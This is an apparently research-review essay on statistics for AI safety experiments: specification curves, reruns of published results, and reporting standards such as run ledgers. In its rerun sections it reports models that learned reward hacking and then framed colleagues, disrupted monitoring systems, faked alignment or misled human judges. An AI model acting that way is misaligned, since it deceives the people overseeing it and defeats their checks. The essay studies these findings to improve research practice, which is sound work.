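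In the team's second study, 88 of 210 data sets gave a significant result for religiosity. Much of the variation came from one answer on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. When Steegen et al. counted women who chose it as being in relationships, most of the results were not significant. They suggest wording the answer more precisely. A multiverse analysis can show which measurement to improve. In the invented experiment, for example, the researchers could resume the crashed run from its last checkpoint, so they wouldn't need a rule for handling it.

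Recording the analysis plan before collecting data (preregistration) stops researchers from choosing an analysis because of its result. But as Steegen et al. point out, it doesn't show whether another reasonable plan would have led to a different conclusion.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) introduces a similar method that also varies the statistical model. A specification is one complete set of analytic choices. Researchers list all the specifications they consider valid, leaving out near-duplicates. They then plot the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks below each one showing the choices that produced it. Finally, they test whether the curve as a whole is more extreme than chance would produce.

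Simonsohn and colleagues applied this to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They identified 1,728 reasonable specifications. The estimate pointed in the predicted direction in 1,704 of them, but only 37 of the results were significant. They then shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times, which removed any real link between names and deaths, and reran all 1,728 analyses each time. At least 37 results were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets, so p = 0.85.

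A second example was much more robust. In a field experiment, employers were less likely to call back applicants with distinctively Black names. This result was significant in 85 of 90 specifications, and the p-value for the whole specification curve was below 0.002.

For a safety experiment, the equivalent test would shuffle the condition labels among whole training runs and recompute every specification after each shuffle. Shuffling labels among individual transcripts would repeat the mistake of treating each transcript as an independent run.

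### "Safety Under Scaffolding"

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) brought specification curves to AI safety. It tested whether models give less safe answers inside a scaffold, a program that splits up a task or adds steps around the model. It used six finished models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, so it measured variation between test questions and between models, not between repeated training runs.

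The models answered questions from four benchmarks on social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and excessive refusal. Each model answered both directly and inside three scaffolds. In ReAct, it could reason in steps and use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticized its answer. In map-reduce, the model divided the question into parts, answered them separately and combined the results. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112.

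Gringras preregistered the hypotheses, the main statistical model and a margin of 2 percentage points for treating two conditions as practically equivalent. The paper lists the later changes, which include a different main statistical model and a sixth AI model. Gringras also planned to run 1,000 to 2,000 specifications, but the main curve has 18. These combine three choices of benchmarks, three choices of models and two rules for answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

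| Scaffold | Change in safe answers, in points | Significant results on the main curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | −0.8 | 12 of 18 |
| Multi-agent | −0.8 | 15 of 18 |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 | 18 of 18 |

The paper contrasts map-reduce, which was significant in 100% of specifications, with the multi-agent scaffold, which was significant in 74.2%. These percentages are not directly comparable because the second comes from a wider exploratory curve that varies nine choices and uses only five models. On that curve, map-reduce was significant in 91.0% of specifications.

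The 74.2% also counts significant improvements in safety, whereas the main analysis found that the multi-agent scaffold made answers slightly less safe, so the direction of its effect depends on the analysis. One plausible reason is that the scaffold helped on some tests and hurt on others, so a pooled score could rise or fall depending on how much weight each test gets. The scaffold raised truthfulness by 4.1 points, but it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions whose passage contained the answer.

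Smaller choices could also reverse results. With ReAct, the scoring program couldn't read 3.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's multiple-choice answers, compared with 1.0% when the model answered directly. Counting these answers as unsafe made ReAct look 1.6 points worse than answering directly, while dropping them made it look 0.6 points better. In an exploratory analysis, DeepSeek's refusal rate fell by 14.2 points when measured by keyword search but rose by 3.6 points when measured by a judge model.

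The map-reduce result is much more robust, at least for these six models, and is significant in all 18 specifications. But the uncertainty estimates in both curves group answers by test question, and neither curve includes an analysis with the model as the unit. The changes for the six models were −15.5, −15.1, −6.9, −6.1, +0.8 and +0.9 points. A t-test that counts each model once gives p = 0.06, so the effect of map-reduce on other models is less certain.

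The cause of the drop also matters for safety. In map-reduce, the calls that answered the separate parts usually didn't see the multiple-choice options. In a smaller test with five models, restoring the options reversed 40% to 91% of the drop for four models and none of it for the fifth. Much of the measured drop may therefore come from how the scaffold presented the questions, which no specification curve based on the original answers could have shown.

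### Why counting specifications can mislead

The percentage of specifications that support a claim depends on which ones the researchers include. In the invented experiment, 6 of the 15 gaps are 0.13 or smaller. All six come from comparing the worst runs or averaging only the runs above 0.5, which are poor ways to measure this safeguard's effect. Without those two summaries, every gap is at least 0.26.

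Treating transcripts from the same run as independent is invalid and can make evidence look stronger. Suppose the team scored 100 transcripts from each run and pooled them this way. If it also dropped the crashed run, the gap in means would be almost ten standard errors, although the permutation test on the same runs gives p = 0.20.

Researchers therefore have to judge which specifications are reasonable, and experts will disagree. In *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis, Short et al. (2026) observe that analytic choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. Researchers can also add or leave out specifications to get the result they want. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* proposes asking a wider group to suggest specifications, which would make such manipulation harder.

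Agreement between specifications is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all use the same data. In the invented experiment, with the crashed run dropped, the mean, median, worst run and share of runs above 0.5 all favor the safeguard. But these four summaries all favor the same condition in 25 of the 35 possible ways to assign the condition labels to the seven finished runs. If each summary independently had an even chance of favoring either condition, all four would agree only one time in eight.

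Simonsohn and colleagues found the same pattern in the hiring experiment. All 90 estimates pointed in the same direction, but this also happened in about a quarter of the shuffled data sets, where names had no effect. The stronger evidence was that 85 of the 90 estimates were significant, which almost never happened after shuffling.

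## What happened when published safety results were rerun?

Reanalysing saved scores can't show whether newly trained models would behave the same way. Few teams have rerun published safety experiments, and those that did usually changed the models, the training environment or the tests, so when their results differ from the originals, it is often hard to tell why.

### Reward hacking and broad misalignment

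In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on exploitable coding tasks from the company's production training. According to the teams that later repeated the experiment, models that learned to hack also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy.

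In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute from openly available components, because outsiders have neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's training environments. They used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The models worked on programming-contest problems whose tests had three known exploits.

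| How the model learned about the exploits | Training runs | Which models learned to hack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hints in the prompt | Each model at three training settings | All four, at most settings |
| Synthetic documents | Two per model | Both Olmo models, neither GPT-OSS model |
| Both, because of a configuration error | Two per model | All four |

Hacking was therefore easy to reproduce, at least when the prompt described the exploits. Misalignment was much less consistent. These are the four runs that learned to hack from documents alone:

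| Run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitoring system | Published average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The two 7B models differ by 26 points on framing a colleague. If each rate comes from about 100 transcripts, which would explain why the rates are whole numbers, that gap is nearly four standard errors, so evaluation noise probably didn't cause it. The models' averages are much closer because the second model was more misaligned on every other evaluation.

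The published average is also lower than it should be. Golechha and colleagues started with six evaluations and dropped two that were poorly suited to open models. In all 12 runs they list, the average equals the sum of the four remaining rates divided by six, as if the dropped evaluations had scored zero. Dividing by four would raise the published average from 12.8% to 19.3%. Dividing by six doesn't affect comparisons among their own models, but it makes misalignment look a third lower in comparisons with other teams' averages.

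The team also replaced the original judges with a single stricter one, because the originals had flagged gibberish and confused answers from smaller models as misaligned. The change seems sensible, but it is another reason not to compare the team's rates directly with Anthropic's.

Their own control, models trained in the same way but with the exploits disabled, is more informative. The hacking 32B models were significantly more misaligned than this control. The evidence for the 7B model was weaker, partly because its control had also become more misaligned. The Llama model that Jose and Stastny trained also became more misaligned when it learned to hack. The original finding has therefore recurred outside Anthropic, but the size of the effect varies a lot between models and evaluations.

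The teams also disagree about whether training on the synthetic documents raises misalignment by itself. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it did not, while Golechha and colleagues found that it did in two of their four models. Golechha and colleagues had not mixed ordinary text into their training documents, which might explain the difference. But when Jose and Stastny tried several mixtures of ordinary text and their own synthetic documents, the initial misalignment did not fall.

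### The dispute over inoculation prompting

Golechha and colleagues tested inoculation prompting by training the 7B Olmo model six times, each with a different prompt ending. Some endings permitted or requested hacking, and others forbade it or were neutral. The models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting the monitor. Anthropic had found the opposite, and inoculation had also worked in Jose and Stastny's experiment.

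The simplest explanation is that six runs, one per prompt, were too few. A permutation test comparing the two prompts that welcomed hacking with the other four could not give a p-value below 1/15, or about 0.07, because there are only 15 ways to choose two runs out of six.

There was also little misalignment to prevent. In the team's main experiment with hints in the prompt, the same model at the same training setting framed a colleague 18% of the time. Eliminating this behavior would have lowered the rate by only 18 points, less than the 26-point gap between the two document-trained 7B models, so one unlucky run could easily have made a successful inoculation prompt look harmful.

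The two experiments also differed in other ways that could matter.

The models are a plausible reason. Golechha and colleagues suspect that small open models associate hacking with bad character less strongly than Claude does. If learning to hack barely changes a model's other behaviour, inoculating the model by permitting it to hack can't prevent much. They tested inoculation on only one model, though, so they can't tell whether model size or family matters.

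They also suggest that models may memorize three easy exploits without becoming more inclined to cheat in general. This can't be the whole explanation, because the environment Jose and Stastny used also rewarded simple tricks, yet hacking there led to misalignment and inoculation helped.

Prompt wording is less likely to explain the disagreement, since both teams report using Anthropic's prompts. Wording can still matter. One inoculation prompt worked unreliably on the document-trained model in Jose and Stastny's experiment, and Anthropic warns in its blog post on the method that effective prompts may be hard to choose in advance. Anthropic also reports that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

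Another possible explanation is a training penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its starting point. Golechha and colleagues used this penalty in all six runs and later came to expect somewhat more misalignment without it. In their main experiment, the 7B model's average misalignment score was 4.3% with the penalty and 4.0% without it, based on one run each, which gives this idea little support for that model.

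The six runs are weak evidence against inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny's evidence for it is better, but it comes from one model and one environment, and their reported permutation tests don't compare ordinary hackers with and without the prompt. Both teams could be right about their own models, although inoculation results in *Steering RL Training* varied widely even between runs of one model.

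The teams agree more about a side effect of inoculation prompting, which is that models start to misbehave earlier in training. In the six Olmo runs, the model learned to hack soonest when the prompt asked it to. O'Brien and colleagues found that inoculation prompting led models to try risky advice earlier. They also note that runs of the same model began to misbehave at different times. The main figure shows the average, so readers can see this only in the plot of individual runs.

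### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained to imitate human judgements scores a language model's answers. In one task, the language model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. After training, it was better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check its answers, but no better at choosing the correct answer. The paper presented this as an unintended effect of a standard training method.

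Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to build on this work. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reran the story task with the original code and got the same pattern, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. They then noticed that, in several runs, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They traced the problem to the inputs. The program cut each story to a few hundred words, and GPT-4o classified nearly nine in ten of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story at all. Since the language model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, training could reward little besides sounding convincing.

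Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then gave both models the full story. This required a language model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%.

More seeds would not have revealed this fault, because every run used the same shortened stories. A hundred runs would only have narrowed the error bar around the same misleading result. Counting the As and Bs in the saved answers took much less work and showed that something was wrong.

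#### What the missing text explains

To separate the causes, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll removed the story text again but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, which is good evidence that the missing text had prevented the model from learning the task. But reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return. This contradicts their summary, which attributes the original hacking entirely to the missing information. The new model or the new prompts may also have mattered.

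Chance is another possible explanation. A model is hacking under their definition if its accuracy falls from 52% to 50% as its reward rises, but not if its accuracy rises from 50% to 51%. A few runs can't reliably distinguish these cases. The rise to 72% is far too large to raise the same doubt.

#### The reply and the limits of the critique

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because people who supervise AI often have no time to read long source texts and many companies can't afford to train on long inputs. The critics answered that the paper never mentioned these limits, and that human judges in the earlier research it followed had help, such as a tool that checked quotations.

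The reply has some merit, because a real developer could train a model this way. But the result would then support only a claim about training with crucial information missing, which is narrower than a claim about standard RLHF.

The critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also has limits. They retrained models in only one of the paper's three set-ups, did not repeat the study with people, and did not test the new model and the new prompts separately. In the programming task, they found that the program cut about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not check how much this affected the results. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people, and dispute only whether this experiment shows it.

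### When models barely learn to hack

A rerun can also fail to find hacking because the model has learned too little. The training method MONA rewards an agent only for the next few steps, using scores from an overseer who considers the long-term consequences. In one test, an agent moves around a small grid and can block a camera to collect a reward twice. The second reward comes only later, so an agent trained to look one step ahead should have no incentive to block the camera unless the overseer approves.

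In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath confirmed the originally reported hacking rates of 91.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0% with MONA. These figures came from data the original team had released, so they don't show whether newly trained agents would behave the same way.

Heath's new runs replaced the perfect overseer with imperfect ones, including some that had learned from examples. Most settings were run with only one seed. The best agent trained with a learned overseer never hacked, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of attempts, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agents. It had trained for 1,536 steps, which is only about 31 attempts of the maximum length if a step is one move.

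Training an agent with ordinary reinforcement learning for the same 1,536 steps would be a better check than running more seeds of the same length, which would not help much. If that agent didn't hack either, the 0% hacking rate would not be evidence that the learned overseer prevents hacking. Heath instead compares the short run with the fully trained agents in the released data.

In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, the problem was instead that the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. The group had built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many different ways. Some of the hacks it did count were genuine but faulty solutions that a weak checker had accepted.

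The group suspected that the cause lay in the models. To test this, it trained several models to imitate examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tried them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used about 25% of them, and Qwen used fewer than 5%.

The model family can't be the whole explanation. In *Steering RL Training*, an even smaller Qwen 3 model learned to hack in every observed run without a safeguard. That environment had one loophole that worked on every problem, while a trick that worked on one of EleutherAI's problems often failed on the next. EleutherAI also found GPT-OSS more prone to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack from documents alone in the experiment by Golechha and colleagues. Failing to elicit hacking in one environment is therefore weak evidence about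 how the same model would behave in another.

### Newer reruns of emergent misalignment

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment of Betley and colleagues, which trains models by imitation instead of reward. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 open models with two seeds each. They called the effect consistent in a model only if, with both seeds, training on insecure code produced significantly more misalignment than training on secure code. Only two models met this standard, and three others showed a significant effect with one seed.

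This rule can exaggerate the differences between models. On a 10-point scale, Qwen3-235B had effects of 1.02 and 1.21 points and counts as consistent. Llama-3.1-70B had a larger average effect, with 0.99 and 2.06 points, but does not count as consistent because the 0.99-point effect wasn't significant.

In all five models with a significant effect, the second seed gave the larger effect. If the seeds were interchangeable, the same seed would give the larger effect in all five models one time in 16. This may be a coincidence, but a seed could also have put the training examples in the same order for several models, in which case their results are not fully independent.

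Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that GPT-4o's original 20% misalignment rate came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. The effect appears in both sets, but readers who remember only the 20% will overestimate how often the model misbehaves.

The length of training also matters. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had learned 93% of the insecure-code skill by step 8 of 40 but showed no significant misalignment. A team that stopped there could have reported that the original finding did not replicate.

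In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a fault more like the one in the shortened stories. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned, recovered after about 40 safe examples, and stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. A little retraining therefore seemed to protect a model from later harm. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched their lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again.

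Some newer work tests many models instead of repeating runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) tests 104 combinations of models and training conditions but does not repeat them with different seeds, because that would take too much computing. The increase in deception was especially consistent across models, which is a kind of replication.

### How reliable is the field as a whole?

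These studies reran six main claims, counting the reward-hacking finding and its remedy separately.

| Claim | New training runs | Result | Likely reason for any difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning to hack causes broad misalignment | Up to 5 per condition | Recurred, with varying strength | Models and evaluations |
| Inoculation prompting prevents this | 1 per prompt in one study, 5 per condition in another | Disputed | Too few runs, and possibly the models |
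| RLHF teaches models to mislead people | A few, on one task | Recurred, then disappeared after corrections | Experiment |
| MONA prevents hacking | None for the main contrast | Matched the released data | None found |
| Insecure code causes misalignment | 2 per open model | Recurred in GPT-4o and some open models | Models, and the rule for significance |
| A little safe training reverses misalignment | One base model, two training orders | Mostly disappeared after a correction | Experiment |

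Two of the six results wholly or mostly disappeared when researchers corrected the set-up. If the six were a random sample of safety results, the 95% confidence interval for the share that would disappear this way would be 4% to 78%.

The safety results that get rerun are not a random sample. Researchers tend to rerun results that are influential, surprising or useful for their own next project, especially when the code is public and the models are small. These results could be more reliable than average, because teams that publish their code may work more carefully, or less reliable, because surprising results are more often wrong.

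Publication of reruns is also selective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes a rebuilt model that exploits flaws in its reward model and hides that it does so. The team released it so that others could practise detecting hidden objectives. If the rebuilt model had behaved normally, it would have been useless for that purpose, and the attempt might never have become public. But failed reruns can attract attention when they contradict a well-known paper, so it is hard to tell whether successful or failed reruns are more likely to go unpublished.

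None of these reruns showed that a published effect was due to lucky seeds, but hardly any could have, because that requires repeating the original experiment many times without changing it. Outsiders can't do that with Anthropic's private training environments. They could do so for the story task, but even the corrected version took Chandna, Fluri and Carroll about three days on eight GPUs per run, so ten runs would need about 5,800 GPU-hours.

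## What should a safety paper report?

A safety paper should list every training run the team started, give each run's score, and state the rules used to compute the published figures from those scores. This takes almost no extra work, and it would let readers check for most aggregation problems without training a model. Existing standards cover parts of this, but those written for AI safety mostly deal with tests of a finished model, so a team can follow them closely without revealing how much its result would change if it repeated the training.

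### Do tools for comparing algorithms suit safety?

Agarwal and colleagues chose their tools for comparing algorithms over many games, and of these tools the interquartile mean suits safety least. Suppose that six of eight runs without a safeguard never hack, and the other two each have a hack rate of 0.9. The ordinary mean is 0.225, but the interquartile mean is 0, because it drops the two highest and two lowest scores and averages the remaining four zeros. Eight runs with a perfect safeguard would also have an interquartile mean of 0, so a paper that reported only this number would hide the safeguard's entire effect.

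Their performance profiles are a better fit. A profile plots, for every possible score, the share of runs above it:

share above t = (number of runs scoring above t) / (number of runs)

In the example, the share is 25% for every hack rate from 0 up to 0.9. With the safeguard, it is 0% throughout. Readers can see how many runs went wrong and how badly.

Another of their measures is the probability that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other. Counting ties as half, a run with the safeguard beats one without it 62.5% of the time. That figure would be the same if the two bad runs had hacked 1% of the time instead of 90%, because the measure ignores the size of the difference. Their "optimality gap" is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. It is more useful if we reverse it to measure how far hack rates exceed a limit. If a hack rate of 0.05 is tolerable,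 the average excess is 0.21 without the safeguard and 0 with it.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing error bars with a stratified bootstrap, which redraws the runs separately for each game, recomputes the overall score, and repeats this many times. This works for Atari because each game has its own agents, so a lucky agent in one game doesn't affect the scores in another.

In many safety experiments, however, the same trained model is scored on every test. A model that learned to hack may do badly on all of them, and redrawing each test's scores separately would mix good and bad runs. If ten tests agreed perfectly, separate redrawing would make the error bar too short by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Redrawing whole runs, with each run's test scores kept together, avoids this problem.

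### Measuring the worst outcomes

Several safety standards recommend reporting the worst results as well as the average. *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, suggests using worst-case statistics to assess risk. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative results in most cases, because even one dangerous answer could do serious harm.

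A maximum tends to rise with the number of attempts, so readers need to know how many there were. However, a report can meet STREAM's minimum requirement without giving the number of test runs, which is required only for full credit.

Conditional value at risk, a measure common in finance, depends less on the number of attempts. At the 10% level, it is the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. Suppose 5% of training runs break out and then hack 90% of the time, while the rest never hack. Half of the worst 10% of runs are break-outs, so the conditional value at risk is 0.45, while the mean over all runs is 0.045.

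Three runs can't estimate the average score of the worst tenth of runs. A tenth of three runs is less than one run, so the estimate is the highest of the three scores. It would be 0 in 86% of experiments and 0.9 in the other 14%, never close to the true value of 0.45. Even with 100 runs, the worst tenth contains only ten runs, and the standard error would be about 0.2.

A team with few runs should publish each run's score and the number of runs above a limit it chose in advance. It can also estimate a tail measure for a single finished model, since the worst 1% of 1,000 transcripts is ten transcripts. This measure describes how bad that model's worst answers are, but not how bad the next training run could be.

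### What existing standards cover

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, introduced a checklist for authors in 2021. Its one question about error bars gave repeated runs with different seeds as an example. By 2024, the guidance was much more detailed. Authors should state which source of variation an error bar covers, how they calculated it, and whether it shows a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetric error bars that include impossible values, such as a negative error rate. These questions suit training experiments well, but authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, such as the cost of computing.

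Standards for safety evaluations are newer. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft US guidance until March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. This interval accounts for the variation from using a different set of similar questions, but not for the variation from training the model again.

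The International Network's guidance excludes tests of how likely models are to behave in a certain way, and most of the safety experiments discussed here are tests of that kind. Its advice on record-keeping is still useful. It recommends that evaluators label each log as a debugging, development or final run, and record the settings they tried and discarded.

| Standard | Useful for training experiments | Main limitation |
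| --- | --- | --- |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Scores for every run, with intervals | The interquartile mean can hide rare bad runs |
| Patterson and colleagues | Intervals for both the mean and individual runs, and caution about dropping outliers | Intervals for individual runs need dozens of runs |
| NeurIPS checklist | Error bars with a stated source of variation | Authors can decline because of cost |
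| McCaslin and colleagues | The mean, the maximum, and results that would contradict the conclusion | "Runs" are repeated tests of a finished model |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Labelled logs and a record of discarded settings | Excludes tests of how models tend to behave |
| ISED | Limitations, conflicts of interest and intervals | Intervals cover new questions, not new training |

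NIST has used 22 language models and three benchmarks to test statistical models that divide the variation in scores among its sources. A safety team could add the training run as another source, though three runs would give only a very rough estimate of how much variation it adds.

Researchers may not follow a published standard. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. They note that researchers have rarely adopted documentation that requires filling in new forms, so their system extracts most of its information from existing records. A list of training runs is also more likely to be complete if the training software writes it automatically.

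### Seven things to report

These seven items would reveal most of the aggregation problems described so far. None of them requires another training run.

1. Every run the team started, including pilots, crashes and runs it left out of the results. Otherwise, readers can't distinguish a safeguard that worked in three runs out of three from one that worked in three out of eight.

2. One score per run for each main measure. This shows how many independent results there are, and readers can calculate the mean or find the worst run for themselves.

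3. The rule for missing data, written down before the results are in. One or two sentences are enough, for example: "A crashed run keeps the score of its last checkpoint. We leave out ungraded transcripts and report worst-case bounds." A team that chooses the rule later may do so because of how it changes the result.

4. The unit of analysis for each interval and test. "Three runs" and "300 transcripts from one run" support very different claims, even when the average is the same.

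5. The rule for choosing checkpoints. The simplest is to score the final checkpoint of every run. If the team picks the best checkpoint, it should measure that checkpoint's hack rate on new transcripts.

6. A label on every error bar, stating what it shows and how many runs it covers. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that when leading AI companies do plot error bars, they almost always show standard errors. Readers may take these for 95% intervals, which are much longer.

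7. The raw scores, in a file that gives the run, checkpoint, prompt and judge for each one. Other researchers can then try a different summary or draw a specification curve.

Publishing transcripts can be dangerous if they describe a working exploit or a weapon. The scores alone reveal much less, so a team can usually release them even when it must withhold the transcripts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that party in the report.

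A paper should list its pilot runs but usually leave them out of the main result. Patterson and colleagues describe a two-stage process in which researchers first choose each algorithm's settings and then run the comparison. Suppose a team tries five sizes of penalty with three runs each and keeps the one with the least hacking. Those three runs will tend to make the penalty look better than it is, so the team needs new runs to measure its effect. The International Network similarly recommends tuning prompts on separate test items, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in measuring what a model can do.

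### A sample run ledger

In this invented experiment, a team planned three runs with a safeguard and three control runs without it, and collected 200 transcripts from each. The team decided in advance to score each run at its step-200 checkpoint. If a run stopped early, the team would use the score from its last checkpoint and would not replace that score with one from a rerun.

| Run | Condition | Seed | Purpose | How it ended | Transcripts graded | Hack rate | In main result? |
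| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Control | 11 | Pilot | Finished | 200 | 71% | No, different learning rate |
| 2 | Control | 21 | Main | Finished | 200 | 78% | Yes |
| 3 | Control | 22 | Main | Finished | 198 | 74% | Yes |
| 4 | Control | 23 | Main | Finished | 200 | 3% | Yes |
| 5 | Safeguard | 21 | Main | Finished | 200 | 2% | Yes |
| 6 | Safeguard | 22 | Main | Diverged at step 140 | 200, from step 120 | 55% | Yes |
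| 7 | Safeguard | 23 | Main | Finished | 181 | 4% | Yes |
| 8 | Safeguard | 22 | Rerun of run 6 | Finished | 200 | 1% | No |

The mean hack rate is 52% without the safeguard and 20% with it. If the team had replaced run 6 with run 8 without disclosing it, the second figure would have been 2%, and the safeguard would have seemed to eliminate almost all hacking. With the ledger, readers can make this comparison and see that the 19 ungraded transcripts in run 7 hardly matter. Even if all 19 contained hacks, the mean with the safeguard would rise by only 3 percentage points.

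Neither version is strong evidence that the safeguard works. A permutation test gives p = 0.30 with run 6 and p = 0.20 with run 8. Run 6 does show that a model can learn to hack despite the safeguard, and a paper that reported only the rerun would have omitted this.

A team could still leave a run out of the ledger. Automatic logging makes this harder to do by accident, and a checksum like the one used in *StructRL* would reveal later changes to the plan. Neither can stop someone determined to deceive readers, but most problems in this field probably come from honest choices that nobody recorded.

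### Matching the claim to the evidence

The same set of runs can be ample evidence for one claim and very weak evidence for another.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Example of suitable wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "This can happen" | One run, transcripts that a person has checked, and a comparison with the model before training | "One of our ten runs learned to hack." |
| "This happens at rate x" | Many runs, all reported, with an interval | "Two of ten runs learned to hack (95% interval 3% to 56%)." |
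| "A is safer than B" | Repeated runs of both in the same environments, an interval for the difference, and a test of ability | "In this environment, A reduced hacking by 60 points over ten runs of each (95% interval 45 to 75)." |

The interval in the second row is so wide that reporting "a 20% chance of hacking" would be misleading. The team would need about 60 runs to estimate a rate near 20% to within 10 points either way. If the team wants to report the share of one model's answers that contain hacks, it can get the same precision from about 60 independent transcripts, but it should say that the rate applies only to that model.

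The third claim also depends on which environments the researchers used to test the two methods. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) compared two algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, on several subsets of Atari games with five seeds each. Which algorithm performed better depended on the games. The ranking of two safeguards could easily reverse in the same way between coding tasks and chat, and more seeds in one environment wouldn't reveal it. The test of ability matters because a safeguard can also reduce hacking by making the model worse at everything.

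Publishing rules that count only comparisons as results can encourage researchers to claim too much. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines have separate categories for negative results and for highly novel ideas that are too broad to validate in a single paper. A team that has found a new kind of misbehaviour in one run may therefore be able to present it as a demonstration, although the second category has a high standard for originality.

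### Is this too expensive?

Reporting the seven items takes little work, but the runs needed to support a strong claim may take a lot of compute. A team that can't do enough runs could instead look for a larger effect, test how one safeguard works rather than rank several, or study a small model.

Short training runs and small models save compute, but their results may not apply to longer runs or larger models. Castro cites evidence that the ranking of algorithms can depend heavily on the length of training, so a safeguard that does best in a short run may not do best in a long one. A reasonable compromise is to estimate the variation with many small runs, then do a few large ones to check whether the effect has a similar size.

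Sharing seeds between conditions could save some runs. As University of Edinburgh course notes explain, it is possible to know which of two models is better without knowing precisely how good either one is. Their example pairs the models' scores on the same test cases. With training runs, if both conditions are equally variable and paired runs have a correlation of r, the variance of the difference is

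2 × (variance between runs) × (1 − r)

A correlation of 0.5 between the results of paired runs would halve the number of pairs needed. Sharing a seed probably doesn't produce a correlation that high in language-model training. In Sahu and Pandey's experiment with web agents, the seed accounted for at most a tenth of the variance, which suggests that sharing seeds would save about a tenth of the pairs. The batch of training data mattered more. Training both conditions in a pair on the same batch, and using a new batch for each pair, could therefore save more if a batch affects both conditions in a similar way.

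A team can also work in stages, using a test such as AdaStop, so that the experiment ends early if the effect is large.

### Would more statistics improve the research?

The machine learning researcher Ben Recht (2025) argues that significance tests and error bars have mostly given the field bad guidance. In Recht's view, systematic errors matter more than sampling errors, and readers don't need dozens of pages of robustness checks when they can try the code and decide for themselves. The only rule Recht wants is a stronger expectation that researchers share their code, data and models.

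Running the original code can expose errors, as it did for critics in the dispute over whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But running the code once is a poor test when results vary between runs. If a safeguard fails in one out of six runs, someone who repeats the training once has an 83% chance of seeing it succeed. Outsiders also can't run experiments that depend on a company's private models and training environments.

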